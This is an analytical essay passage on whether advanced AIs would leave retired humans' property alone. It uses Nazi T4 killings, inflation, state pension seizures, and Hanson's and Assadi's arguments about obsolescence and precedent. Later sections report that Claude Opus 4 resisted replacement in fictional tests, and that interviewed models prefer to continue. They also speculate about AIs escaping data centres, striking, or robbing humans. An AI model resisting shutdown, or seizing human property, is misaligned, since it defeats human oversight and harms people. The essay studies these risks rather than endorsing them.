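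T4's doctors chose their victims from questionnaires that recorded how much work each patient could do. Hohendorf reports that research on 30,000 victims' records identified a lack of productive work as the decisive criterion. According to the German memorial site T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*, patients who worked productively and independently were the most likely to survive, while those who could manage only simple tasks such as weaving mats or gluing bags were in particular danger. Whether a patient's illness was hereditary made no practical difference. The historian Yehuda Bauer, in a foreword to *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (Bailer and Wetzel, 2019), finds that most documents from the period mention economic reasons, not hereditary ones. Jewish patients were the exception, because T4 killed them solely for their origin, however well they worked, according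 to T4-Denkmal's *The victims and their families*.

This is the clearest modern case of a state killing people because they did not work, but it spared most retirees. Hohendorf notes that, for political reasons, the organisers at first did not kill older patients, war veterans and foreigners. They seem to have expected the public to object less to the murder of people it rarely saw than to the murder of people who had earned its gratitude. The regime later killed geriatric patients too, but it never set out to kill pensioners in general.

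Family ties gave some protection. Many patients had lost touch with their relatives after years in institutions, and T4-Denkmal's *Family members* reports that these patients were especially likely to die. Some families got a patient out at the last minute or saved one by petitioning officials. Schmidt-Michel and Müller (2018), in *Der Umgang mit Angehörigen der Opfer der Aktion „T4*, describe how families in Württemberg, in south-western Germany, began keeping sick relatives at home as rumours about the killings spread during 1940. The Weissenau asylum admitted 137 patients in the first half of that year and 86 in the second. In September the state's interior ministry banned asylums from discharging patients without its permission, which left families with few legal ways to get anyone out.

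Historians disagree about how much the families resisted. Götz Aly argues that relatives tacitly consented. Schmidt-Michel and Müller found mainly fear, helplessness and protest in the records they examined, but some of those records are statements that asylum doctors made after the war and may have shaped to protect themselves. Some relatives did welcome the deaths. In the early 1920s, the head of a home for disabled children asked parents whether they would accept a painless end to their child's life if experts judged the child incurable. Of the 162 who replied, 119 said yes. Answering a hypothetical question is very different from handing over a child, but the result shows that no one could assume that parents would want their disabled children kept alive.

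Even determined relatives could fail to prevent a killing. *Nazi Medicine*, from the Austrian resistance archive DÖW, reports that Anna Wödl tried desperately to save her disabled son Alfred, but staff at the Spiegelgrund clinic in Vienna murdered him in February 1941, when he was six. This appears to contradict Bauer, who writes that he knows of no case in which the authorities killed someone against the express demand of close relatives.

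The law also failed to protect these patients from the government, although nobody had repealed it and the courts and statutes worked well enough for other Germans. Hitler authorised the killings in a secret letter, and T4 sent families death certificates with invented causes of death. Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, pointed out in a sermon on 3 August 1941 that the penal code still punished murder with death. According to the text in German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen’s Sermon*, he had told the state prosecutor and the police about a planned removal of patients and had heard of no action by either.

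Galen's most effective argument was that his listeners and their families could become victims too. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Bishop Condemns The Killing Of People With Disabilities* quotes his warning that if people may kill the unproductive, "woe betide us all when we become old and frail". A report to the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, shows that officials feared families with a son at the front would believe Galen's claim that the state would also kill badly wounded soldiers. People who might have ignored the killing of strangers in an asylum could easily imagine a soldier in the family coming home unable to work.

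On 24 August Hitler ordered the gassing to stop. The museum attributes this to public knowledge of the killings and to the protests. Official correspondence supports that view. One propaganda official wanted to hang Galen, but Goebbels feared that this would cost the regime the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, for the rest of the war. Protest was dangerous for less famous critics. T4-Denkmal's *Church representatives* describes how Paul Gerhard Braune, a Protestant pastor, sent Hitler a memorandum about the murders in 1940 and spent three months in custody.

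Protest was probably not the only cause of the halt. Bauer also mentions setbacks on the eastern front and a need for hospital beds after British air raids. T4's planners had also just passed their target of 70,000 deaths. Protest may not fully explain an earlier halt either. The killing centre at Grafeneck in Württemberg stopped work in December 1940 after protests reached the top of the government, but Schmidt-Michel and Müller note that half of all asylum patients in the region were already dead.

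The murders continued. T4 kept its organisation, and staff in ordinary hospitals killed patients by starvation and drug overdoses until the end of the war. Pearce, in *Remembering the ‘Unwanted’ Victims*, puts the dead at some 200,000 in Germany and Austria and at least 100,000 elsewhere in occupied Europe. Bauer's figure is much lower, at around 100,000 Germans. On Pearce's numbers, the 70,273 people in T4's own count were about a third of the victims in Germany and Austria. The protests forced the government to hide the killing better and may have slowed it, but they did not save most of the patients.

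### Savings lost to inflation

Far more retirees have lost their money than their lives, and inflation caused much of the loss. Before the First World War, a US dollar cost about 4.2 German marks. In November 1923 it cost 4.2 trillion, and the government replaced each trillion old marks with one mark of a new currency. A retired teacher who had put 100,000 marks into government bonds before the war now held a claim worth less than the smallest coin. Laws passed in 1925 restored part of the value of some debts, including a quarter of the original value of many mortgages, but gave holders of government bonds much less.

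Russia's government lifted controls on most prices in January 1992, and prices rose about 26-fold within the year. Savings that earned no interest could then buy about 4 percent of what they had bought before. The bank still owed each saver the full number of roubles, and nobody had confiscated the accounts.

Inflation destroys the value of claims to a fixed sum of money, such as bonds, deposits and private annuities. Someone who owns a house or a share in a factory still has it afterwards, though rent controls or a slump may reduce what it earns.

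Pensions paid out of current contributions also suffered, but governments could repair them. German pension insurers lost most of their reserves in 1923 and resumed paying from workers' contributions. Russia raised its pensions repeatedly in 1992, though not fast enough to keep up with prices. In West Germany's currency reform of 1948, savers eventually received about 6.5 new marks for every 100 old marks in the bank, while the government converted wages and pensions at one to one. An old person with only a state pension therefore fared better than one who had relied on savings.

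### Pension funds taken by the state

Governments have also taken retirement savings directly. In the 1990s Argentina, Hungary and Poland required many workers to pay part of their pension contributions into individual accounts, which private companies invested. All three governments later took back much or all of the money.

| Country | What the government did | What members received |
|---|---|---|
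| Argentina, 2008 | Closed the private system and moved roughly $30 billion to the state | Rights to a public pension |
| Hungary, 2010–11 | Told about three million members that those who kept their accounts would stop earning a state pension. Nearly all gave them up | Rights to a public pension |
| Poland, 2014 | Took just over half of the funds' assets, mainly government bonds, and cancelled the bonds | A matching credit in the public system |

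Each government had some defence. Argentina acted during a financial crisis that had reduced the value of the accounts, and all three countries had been borrowing to pay current pensions while contributions went into the private funds. But the money also eased their budgets immediately, while the promises they made in return would come due over decades.

These takeovers turned owned income into transferred income. A Hungarian worker who had owned a share of a fund now had a promise of a pension, which future parliaments could change. She might still have ended up with a similar pension, but she had lost the legal protection that comes with ownership. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2015 that the money in the funds had always been public because it came from compulsory contributions. None of the three governments took members' houses or the shares they had bought for themselves.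 Retirement savings were most exposed where the state had created the accounts and written their rules.

The account holders could vote, but they lost their accounts anyway. Most of them were still working, so the takeovers were not simply a case of workers robbing retirees. A majority will sometimes accept the loss of its own property if the government offers a plausible substitute.

The U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but the Supreme Court has ruled that a Social Security pension is not property. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid Social Security taxes for about nineteen years and began to draw an old-age pension in 1955. The government deported him in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Court upheld the loss of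 his pension by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Congress could not adjust the system to changing conditions if every worker had a property right to future benefits. The Court also said that Congress may not withdraw benefits in a patently arbitrary way.

Retirees have a stronger claim in court to income from what they own, but income from transfers has often recovered better after a currency collapse. A retiree with some of each is safer than one who depends on only one.

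### How often do rich countries strip retirees of everything?

Defenders of the analogy can reply that old people in rich countries normally experience nothing like this. Governments there trim pensions, raise retirement ages and let inflation reduce the value of savings, but they very rarely leave retirees with nothing. Even the pension takeovers replaced one income with another. Nestor lost his whole pension, but Congress had aimed the law at a small group of deportees, and tens of millions of other Americans have kept collecting theirs. Most killings of the old stem from famine and extreme poverty, and Hanson expects the opposite of those conditions in an economy that doubles every month.

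The reply describes the past few decades well, but it is weaker over a longer period. A German born in 1880 could have lost most of her bank savings at 43 and again at 68, and seen her government murder hospital patients in between. The country's wealth did not prevent the murders. Germany could afford to feed its asylum patients, but its officials decided that the money and beds had better uses.

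## Would AIs protect retired humans because they too will become obsolete?

The witch killers of Meatu did not expect to end up in their victims' position. An AI will never be an elderly human, but it might expect to become obsolete when newer workers can do its work better and more cheaply. An obsolete AI that still owned property would have the same problem as a retired human, because stronger workers could take its property without losing any labour they needed. If AIs foresaw this, they might protect retired humans in order to protect their own future selves.

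### Retired ems as allies

Hanson's ems retire by slowing down. An em running at a thousandth of normal speed needs about a thousandth of the hardware, so savings that would pay for a few weeks of working life can last indefinitely. Scott Alexander's review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex gives an example. Hardware for one em at normal speed costs $100 a year, and the em has saved $10. At a thousandth of normal speed it needs 10 cents a year, which it can earn by putting its savings in a bond that pays 1 percent. It then experiences about one week for every nineteen years outside. Alexander also describes thousands of copies of one em pooling their savings and choosing one at random to retire on the whole sum, while the others end.

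Like a human who lives on investments, a retired em of this kind depends on savings and is so slow that a great deal can happen around it before it reacts. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that humans and retired ems will both care greatly about what follows the em era. If that era lasts two years and normal speed means human speed, Alexander's retiree would experience all of it in under eighteen hours. Working ems would have time for many wars and revolutions in the same period. Hanson thinks that such upheavals are probably the main long-run danger to humans, and that retired ems would be allies in preventing them. Alexander compares these ems to members of AARP, the American lobby for older people. He suggests that they might win disproportionate political power, which would protect slow, rich people in general.

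Retired ems might have little power if Hanson's other forecasts are right. He thinks em democracies would probably weight votes by speed, and that rulers would usually run faster than their subordinates. A typical em worker would run a thousand times faster than a human, so a million ems retired at human speed would have the voting weight of a thousand workers. A debate that took those workers a full day would last less than a minute and a half for the retirees. Retired ems could hire fast ems to argue for them, but humans could do the same without the retirees' help.

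Many ems would never retire. Hanson expects most of them to be copies that do one short task and then end, so they would have no old age to protect. They might still care about their clan, the group of copies descended from the same person, and Hanson expects clan loyalty to be strong.

Retired ems would also be more reliable as humans' allies against war than against confiscation. A war that wrecked em cities would hurt every saver, so a retired em that helped prevent one would protect humans whether or not it cared about them. But a law could confiscate human land and leave em savings alone. Retired ems could support such a law, and they might even profit from it.

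### AIs that newer models replace

Unlike ems, ordinary AI software does not grow inflexible with age. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, stay the same for as long as someone stores them. The model becomes obsolete only when something better arrives. Guive Assadi bases his version of the argument on this kind of obsolescence. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that Barnett and his co-authors run.

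Assadi's argument requires AIs that can own property, because an obsolete AI without any would have nothing for newer AIs to take. He would give AIs with lasting goals the right to refuse work, earn wages and hold assets such as land, shares and bonds, though he thinks this makes no sense for the models of early 2026.

In his interview on AXRP, Assadi described an economy with three kinds of AI, called A, B and C from weakest to strongest. All three do useful work, while humans are weaker than any of them and do none. He argued that if the stronger AIs took everything humans owned, the A AIs would realise that they could be next.

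Filan, the host, asked why they would think so, since the A AIs still do useful work and the others could draw an obvious line between those who contribute and those who don't. Assadi replied that the A AIs will probably stop being useful one day but still own what they have earned, putting them in the same position as the humans. A rule that the useless may lose everything would therefore be bad for the A AIs too.

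Assadi did not want to rely heavily on the comparison with human retirees, because people have norms about the old that are specific to humans. He thinks property rights do not depend on a human instinct, because hunter-gatherers expect a good hunter to share his kill, and they ridicule, shun and sometimes murder one who refuses. He concludes that AIs without human instincts could still respect property rights. In his argument, AIs spare humans out of self-interest, so it matters whether they would expect to become obsolete.

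### Why an AI might not fear obsolescence

An AI might expect to be upgraded instead of replaced. Assadi answered that humans might be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be much easier to improve, because engineers can inspect their artificial neurons, keep records of their training and design them to accept later changes, while evolution did not design brains to be updated. He admitted that AI development had so far mostly produced bigger and more confusing systems, and Assadi pointed out that a digital copy of a human brain would be as open to inspection as an AI. But upgrades don't support the retiree analogy, whether or not humans get them too. If only AIs can keep up, they have no reason to expect to end up in the humans' position. If humans can also keep up, they can go back to work and no longer need AIs to tolerate their idleness.

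AIs might also stop improving. Filan found it plausible that they would keep improving long after overtaking humans, but he could imagine a point at which nobody could build a better AI from the same matter. Assadi thought that point was far away. He said that tastes would change even then, and the AIs best at making one fashionable rubber bracelet might not be best at making the next. This is a milder form of obsolescence, because an old fashion can return and an AI may be able to learn a new one.

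The argument could fail if AIs knew when progress would end. The last AIs would have no successors to fear, so no earlier generation would gain by setting them a good example. Support for the old collapses in the same way in the overlapping-generations model when people know which generation will be the last. AIs that did not know how much progress remained would have more reason to protect retired humans.

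Assadi also considered whether AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth. Filan replied that anyone who builds an AI to work would prefer one without that desire. Assadi agreed, other things being equal, but said that the prospect of retirement can motivate people, such as startup founders who work hard for ten years in the hope of a life of leisure. He did not want to rest the argument on this. A developer might get the same effort by training an AI to enjoy its job.

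The argument is hardest to make for the most capable AIs, because they may never be surpassed. Filan imagined an economy in which these AIs made up 60 percent of the workforce, less capable AIs made up the other 40 percent, and humans did no work. Assadi answered that the most capable AIs would still need the others' labour. If they took human property, the less capable AIs might expect to lose their own property next, and go on strike or demand higher wages. That could cost the most capable AIs more than the human property was worth.

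Filan pointed out that the most capable AIs could kill the less capable ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors have never had this option. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs facing capture could destroy their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought valuable computers might be much better protected by then, and they left the question open. Assadi added that an economy may always need small, cheap AIs for repetitive work, in which case the most capable AIs would have to build replacements for those they killed.

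If so, the small AIs might have little reason to strike, because an AI that expects permanent demand for its work has less cause to see an attack on idle humans as a threat to itself. The exception is an AI that expects a newer small AI to replace it. The AIs with the most reason to strike are those about to lose their jobs, and employers can easily do without them.

A strike would also have no effect on AIs that need nobody else. Assadi put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 percent even if governments followed his advice, and at perhaps twice that if they did not. He attributed a large part of the risk to the possibility that one AI, or a well-coordinated society of them, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and stops depending on it.

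### How likely must obsolescence be?

The island example in the overlapping-generations model gives a rough idea of how likely obsolescence would have to be for an AI to gain by supporting retired humans. A worker there had 10 units of fruit and gained by giving up 5 if the chance of collecting 5 later was above about 41 percent. For an AI, the corresponding chance is that it will be obsolete and still have something to lose. If someone deletes the AI, or upgrades it so that it keeps working, it gains nothing from having supported others.

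An AI benefits from the rule only if several things happen. Suppose it sees an 80 percent chance of becoming obsolete, a 70 percent chance that it would then still be running and own something, and a 60 percent chance that, if so, newer AIs would keep the rule. Multiplying these gives about 34 percent. That is above the threshold of about 16 percent for giving up 1 unit, so the AI would give up 1, but it would refuse to give up 5.

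Filan argued that newer AIs might not keep the rule. Each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of stealing from humans, and once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. Among a hundred such AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one theft is about 39 percent. Assadi shared this concern but thought AIs might police one another, because a theft would endanger the whole system.

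Leaving people's property alone may cost an AI less than paying them a pension. Suppose an AI earns 10 units while it works and has 5 more saved for when it is obsolete. Its share of the proceeds from robbing humans would be 1 unit.

- If it joins the robbery, it gets √11 now. If it later becomes obsolete, newer AIs follow its example and it has nothing.
- If it refuses, it gets √10 now and √5 when it is obsolete, provided that the rule holds.

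Refusing is better when the chance of benefiting from the rule is above (√11 − √10)/√5, or about 7 percent. On these numbers, even a small risk of obsolescence could protect human property. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest where humans live on what they own and have little wealth compared with the AIs.

The square roots suit people, who gain less from each extra unit, but an AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible might value every unit equally. It would gain nothing by moving 5 units from its working life to its retirement, even if it were certain to collect them, unless the sum grew in between. In the robbery example, it would refuse only if the chance of benefiting from the rule were above 20 percent.

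### A chain of support that leaves humans out

Even AIs that were certain to become obsolete might not support humans. The overlapping-generations model does not specify which generation must be supported first. One generation of AIs, A, could support humans, and the next, B, could then support A. Or the chain could start with B supporting A, and humans would get nothing. AIs that support their predecessors would have the same reason to do so in either chain, because they would have the same prospect of being supported later.

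AIs would also keep more for themselves by leaving humans out. The A AIs would keep all 10 units while they worked and still receive 5 when they were obsolete. Later generations would keep more too, because humanity, unlike an old islander, would go on needing support alongside each new group of obsolete AIs. For example, if each working AI gave 5 units to obsolete AIs and would have to give 1 more to support humans, leaving humans out would let it keep that extra unit.

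| Whom working AIs support | What each gives up | Satisfaction if certain to collect 5 units | Chance of collecting above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete AIs only | 5 units | √5 + √5 = 4.47 | 41 percent |
| Obsolete AIs and humans | 6 units | √4 + √5 = 4.24 | 52 percent |

An AI that put its chance of collecting at 45 percent would therefore support other AIs but not join a scheme that included humans. AIs could treat property similarly, respecting one another's while dividing up what humans own, if they could keep that exception from spreading to AI property.

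Human societies have often treated people who used to work differently from people who never did. Most pension systems tie benefits to past wages. The Nazi government murdered patients who could not work, but it did not set out to kill pensioners in general. An obsolete AI would have a record of paid work, while a human born after AIs had taken over the economy would have none.

Other rules would include humans. If each generation supported its makers, humans would have the first claim because they made the first AIs. AIs that ignored this claim would weaken their own claim on the AIs they build later. AIs might also keep a general rule that protects everyone who has stopped working, because they inherited it from human law. Either rule could last, since the AIs that followed it could expect the same treatment later. But a rule that covered only AIs could last for the same reason. Under the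 model, selfish AIs could therefore support retired humans, but there is no reason to predict that they would.

### How developers treat retired models

AI models already become obsolete quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4, one of the company's models, as retired on 15 June 2026, about thirteen months after the model's version date of 14 May 2025. Requests to a retired model fail, so Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice to switch to another model.

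In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It said it would interview models about their development and use and record any preferences they had about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to particular models. Anthropic then developed a standard process and published a support page.

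Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3. According to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service. When the model expressed interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users, staff suggested a blog and agreed to post its essays weekly for at least three months. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every model. It says that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

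Most of the other retired models are in storage, like an em that has slowed to a complete stop. Opus 3 has something closer to a pension, but it lasts only as long as the company is willing to pay for the computers. Neither arrangement resembles the owned income that Assadi's AIs would want to protect.

Anthropic's reasons also differed from those in his argument. It mentioned users' attachment to older models, their value for research and, more speculatively, the models' welfare. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. These are decisions by humans about AIs, so they are weak evidence of how AIs would treat humans or one another.

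The models' preferences are also hard to determine. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to misconduct when it had no other options. The successor's values matter because an AI that cared mainly about its goals might accept obsolescence if newer AIs shared them, and would then have little interest in a safe retirement.

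Anima Labs, a research group that objects to how AI labs retire models, has collected 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own retirement. It reports that all current Claude models prefer to continue, whatever the interviewer's attitude. But Anthropic warns that such answers can depend on the context of the interview and on how much the model trusts the company. A model that says it wants to keep running may also not care about keeping property.

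These preferences seem to change between models. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay for Anima Labs, reports that newer Claude models mind retirement much less than older ones. Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Deliberate training could have a similar effect, and Anthropic says that addressing models' resistance to replacement partly involves training them to see it more positively. Developers have good reason to do this because a model that fears replacement may try to prevent it. But if training also made AIs indifferent to their treatment after they became obsolete, they would have no selfish reason to protect retired humans.

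## Could AIs take human property without endangering their own?

An AI that never expected to become obsolete could still have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. If AIs took everything humans owned, each AI might wonder whether its own property would be taken next. This precedent argument applies to income from property but not to state benefits.

### Why Americans don't seize Alaska

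Guive Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, a rule that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. Drivers keep to the right, for example, because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same, whether or not they like or fear one another. Similarly, a woman will put her savings into a bakery if she expects other people to keep treating it as hers.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. If they split the proceeds equally, each person would get about $3,000. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but more out of fear of the consequences. People in other states would worry about losing their own property in the same way. They would also work and invest less,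 so even those who kept everything would find less to buy.

On AXRP, Filan doubted that the example applied to AIs. Alaskans own guns, do useful work and live much as he does, so he can easily imagine being in their place. Far more capable AIs might not see themselves in humans who produce nothing. Assadi replied that weak groups can inflict heavy losses on a conqueror, as insurgents often do, but he put more weight on the damage AIs would do to their own economy.

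Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921, as evidence of that damage. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and tried to eliminate private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war and had just lost a world war, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse.

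In 1921 Lenin let peasants sell their surplus again and legalised private trade, and the economy recovered over the following years. This supports Assadi's view that people produce little when they cannot keep the proceeds. But the government never gave the great estates back to the landlords or the large factories back to their shareholders. The recovery depended on peasants trusting that they could keep and sell their harvest, and they could trust this even while the old owners stayed dispossessed. Humans who live on rent in an AI economy would resemble the landlords more than the peasants, so the example does less to show that their property would be safe.

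Japan's land reform after the Second World War also suggests that a government can take one group's property without making other owners fear for theirs. Under American occupation, the government forced landlords to sell most of the farmland they rented out, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. The Japanese economy then grew rapidly for more than two decades. The reform may have had little to do with that growth, but it clearly did not destroy confidence in property. Tenants got the land they already farmed, and factory owners could see that the law applied to rural landlords and not to them.

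Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs could easily switch to another focal point. He considers three rival rules, each of which would leave humans with nothing: AIs might recognise property only for a single superintelligence, only for those with superhuman powers of coordination, or only for AIs.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Assadi hopes to give AIs a reason to defend property law by letting them earn wages and own assets. An AI with no legal standing risks little by joining a revolt, while one with savings and trading partners could lose both. He thinks the incentive would work even on many misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what their makers or humans in general want. An AI that cared only about paperclips might prefer to own the whole world, but if it could not win a revolution alone, it could work, invest and spend its earnings on paperclips. Salib and Goldstein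 (2026) similarly argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that punishment cannot deter an AI with nothing to lose.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that AIs without rights could try to copy themselves out of the data centres that confine them, or campaign for the right to own property and sign contracts. Assadi fears a violent revolt. Slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French. If humans owned every AI, the obvious sides in a conflict would be the AIs and their owners.

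Assadi also expects property rights to improve AI training. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its costs only if it had trained them to want to pay it back. Filan asked why anyone would build such an AI, and had earlier wondered whether such proposals were secretly proposals to pause AI development. Assadi answered that they would pause development only if alignment, the work of giving AIs the goals their makers intend, turned out to be hard. As a compromise, the law could give developers a share of each AI's earnings.

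Filan noted that a company able to train AIs to hand over their wages could probably train them to leave humans alone, which would make the safeguard unnecessary. Assadi agreed, provided developers could rely on always being able to do this. But he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations, and he wants property law in place before that happens.

The safeguard would probably make AIs very rich. Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *Dos Capital* that AIs with property rights would end up with all the capital even if everyone kept respecting human property. Assadi also expects AIs to control most property eventually, but he thinks this will happen under almost any policy. He thinks humans need a secure claim to whatever they still own.

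### When would robbery pay?

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the precedent argument depends on. Suppose humans hold a share h of all wealth and AIs hold the rest, 1 − h. The AIs can take the human share without a fight. There is a chance q that they will then read the robbery as a precedent that threatens AI property too. If they do, investment and trade suffer, and AIs lose a fraction d of their own wealth. Robbery pays on average when

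h > q × d × (1 − h).

Let d be 0.3, so that a bad precedent costs AIs 30 percent of what they own. If humans hold 1 percent of all wealth and robbing them has a 50 percent chance of setting that precedent, AIs gain 1 percent of all wealth and expect to lose 14.9 percent, so they should leave humans alone. If the chance is only 2 percent, they expect to lose 0.6 percent and robbery pays. If humans hold half of all wealth, robbery pays whether the chance is 2 percent or 50 percent.

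| Human share of wealth | Robbery pays if the chance of a precedent is below |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 5 percent | 18 percent |
| 10 percent | 37 percent |
| 20 percent | 83 percent |
| 25 percent | Pays even if a precedent is certain |

As in the robbery example with obsolete AIs, humans are safer when they own little compared with the AIs.

The chance q that taking human property sets a precedent depends mainly on how clear the line between humans and AIs looks. If every AI is sure that only humans will lose their property, q is close to zero and even a 1 percent share is worth taking. If AIs can think of several ways the next line might be drawn between AIs, q is high.

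The danger would also change over time. In the early years humans would own most things, so the temptation to rob them would be large. According to the formula, if humans owned half of everything and the chance of a precedent was 50 percent, a war would have to cost AIs about 85 percent of their own wealth to make robbery unprofitable. But the formula leaves out two early protections: humans would have armies and do work that AIs needed. Much later, humans might own too little to be worth the risk. The most dangerous time could be in between, when AIs could already win easily and humans still held perhaps a tenth of all wealth.

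That period might also tempt humans to strike first. Salib and Goldstein compare it to the "Thucydides Trap", in which a power that expects to be overtaken attacks while it still can. AIs that foresaw such an attack would have a reason to fight unrelated to human property.

The formula also assumes that AIs share the gains and the damage as a single group, but a small group of AIs could keep what it took and leave others with most of the damage. Suppose humans hold 1 percent of wealth and the chance of a precedent is again 50 percent. Any group of AIs that owned less than about 7 percent of all wealth would profit from taking the human share, although AIs as a whole would lose. The precedent argument therefore works only if AIs police one another, as Assadi hopes they will. Their reason for doing so would be the same one human governments have for punishing burglary, which is to protect property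 in general.

### Would AIs see humans as fellow owners?

Critics think the line between humans and AIs would be very clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answer the precedent argument in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he was a thief who might rob you too. They expect AIs to view human property the same way. A reader of Hanson's *Retiring Humans* objected that robots would have a clear characteristic to unite around, which today's societies lack. Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) that AIs could agree to recognise one another's property without including humans in the agreement.

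This objection has some historical support. A property system can evidently exclude a large group and still work for everyone else. Jewish Germans held their houses and businesses under the same civil code as their neighbours. After 1933 the Nazi government and private buyers pressed them to sell for far less than their property was worth, and the state later confiscated most of what remained. The regime also seized the assets of trade unions and political opponents, but most Germans kept their homes and savings, and many bought Jewish property cheaply. In the American South before the Civil War, the law generally barred enslaved people from owning property, while courts enforced slaveholders' contracts and titles for generations.

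Assadi reads the Nazi case differently, citing Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews, but he became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. Assadi concludes that people who want to be safe should avoid violating anyone's rights. That may be wise advice, but most Germans didn't follow it. Niemöller saw the danger because the regime was targeting members of his congregation, while most people could see that they weren't targets.

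Assadi also doubts that AIs would unite against humans merely because they are different. Most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war, and most wars do not aim at extermination. Wars of extermination tend to come from an irrational ideology, or from a state using forces it built as a deterrent to keep its threats credible. He expects future conflicts to be between mixed groups of humans and AIs, or later between AIs. He finds current AIs culturally familiar, and thinks the values of most leading models are closer to his own than the average person's are.

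Shared ownership could make human property even harder to separate from AI property. Suppose an AI bank has lent money against a woman's house, and she and several AIs own shares in a company that rents a field from her. If a decree said humans could own nothing, the bank would lose its collateral and the company's lease would be in dispute. Those AIs would lose money even if they were certain that AI property was safe. The decree could compensate them, but AIs would then have to settle who owed what to whom, which could start the disputes they wanted to avoid.

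### One law for humans and AIs

Hanson's advice amounts to making that line harder to draw. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he repeats his 2010 suggestion to make the difference between "them" and "us" less prominent relative to other differences. He has also long set the condition that AIs use the same law with humans as among themselves, which would serve the same purpose.

If humans had their own property registry and courts, AIs could quickly close both without disrupting contracts between AIs. If humans and AIs shared a registry and courts, AIs would have to change rules that their own claims depended on to take human property. They could still do this, because a legislature can add an exception for humans to a general law. A shared system would make such an exception more visible and perhaps harder to limit to humans, but would not rule it out.

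Hanson also wants courts to strictly enforce retirement and bequest contracts. A retirement contract protects people's own savings, while a bequest contract leaves money to later generations on condition that they preserve something the giver cared about, such as a religion, a custom or loyalty to a family. Hanson notes that ordinary interest would give older generations enormous sums to pay with. At 5 percent a year, $100,000 grows to about $1.7 billion in two centuries. A human could leave such a fund to AIs that agreed to protect her descendants' property. Hanson expects AIs to keep such promises for fear of unravelling contract law.

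One of his observations counts against this. Courts today enforce few conditions of this kind, because people dislike letting the "dead hand" of past generations control the living, yet contract law still works. When a court ignores a great-grandfather's wish that his heirs stay in the family church, banks have no reason to worry about their loans. Societies can refuse one kind of claim and honour the rest, and AIs might come to see human property claims as another case of past generations controlling the living.

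Hanson grants that his approach might not work in every scenario, but he recommends it over Chalmers's ideal of proving that AIs and all their successors will always have benign values. Enforcing contracts seems easier and safer to him than the strict controls such a proof would require, and it has many successful precedents.

### Conquered peoples

People who expect AIs to take human property often point to conquests by technologically stronger societies. Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols reportedly considered killing the people of northern China and turning their farms into pasture, but their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

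These cases offer limited comfort to people who do no work. The Mongols spared farmers who would keep growing taxable crops, and the Spanish and British used local rulers to help them govern, but an AI economy might have no such use for humans.

Assadi concedes that Tasmania is the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational for the conqueror. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by his account its small population gradually lost much of its technology. He says the British found no authority they could negotiate with. Colonists killed many Tasmanians in the 1820s and early 1830s, and the government sent most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Tasmanian Aboriginal people today descend from the few who survived.

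Assadi gives two reasons why humans might fare better than the Tasmanians did. The gap in ability was already huge when the British arrived, while AIs will overtake humans gradually. The Tasmanians and the British had also never shared a property system, while AIs would have joined the human one decades before they could do without it. Filan thought the gap in ability would presumably become just as large in the end, and Assadi agreed, which would leave only the shared property system to protect humans.

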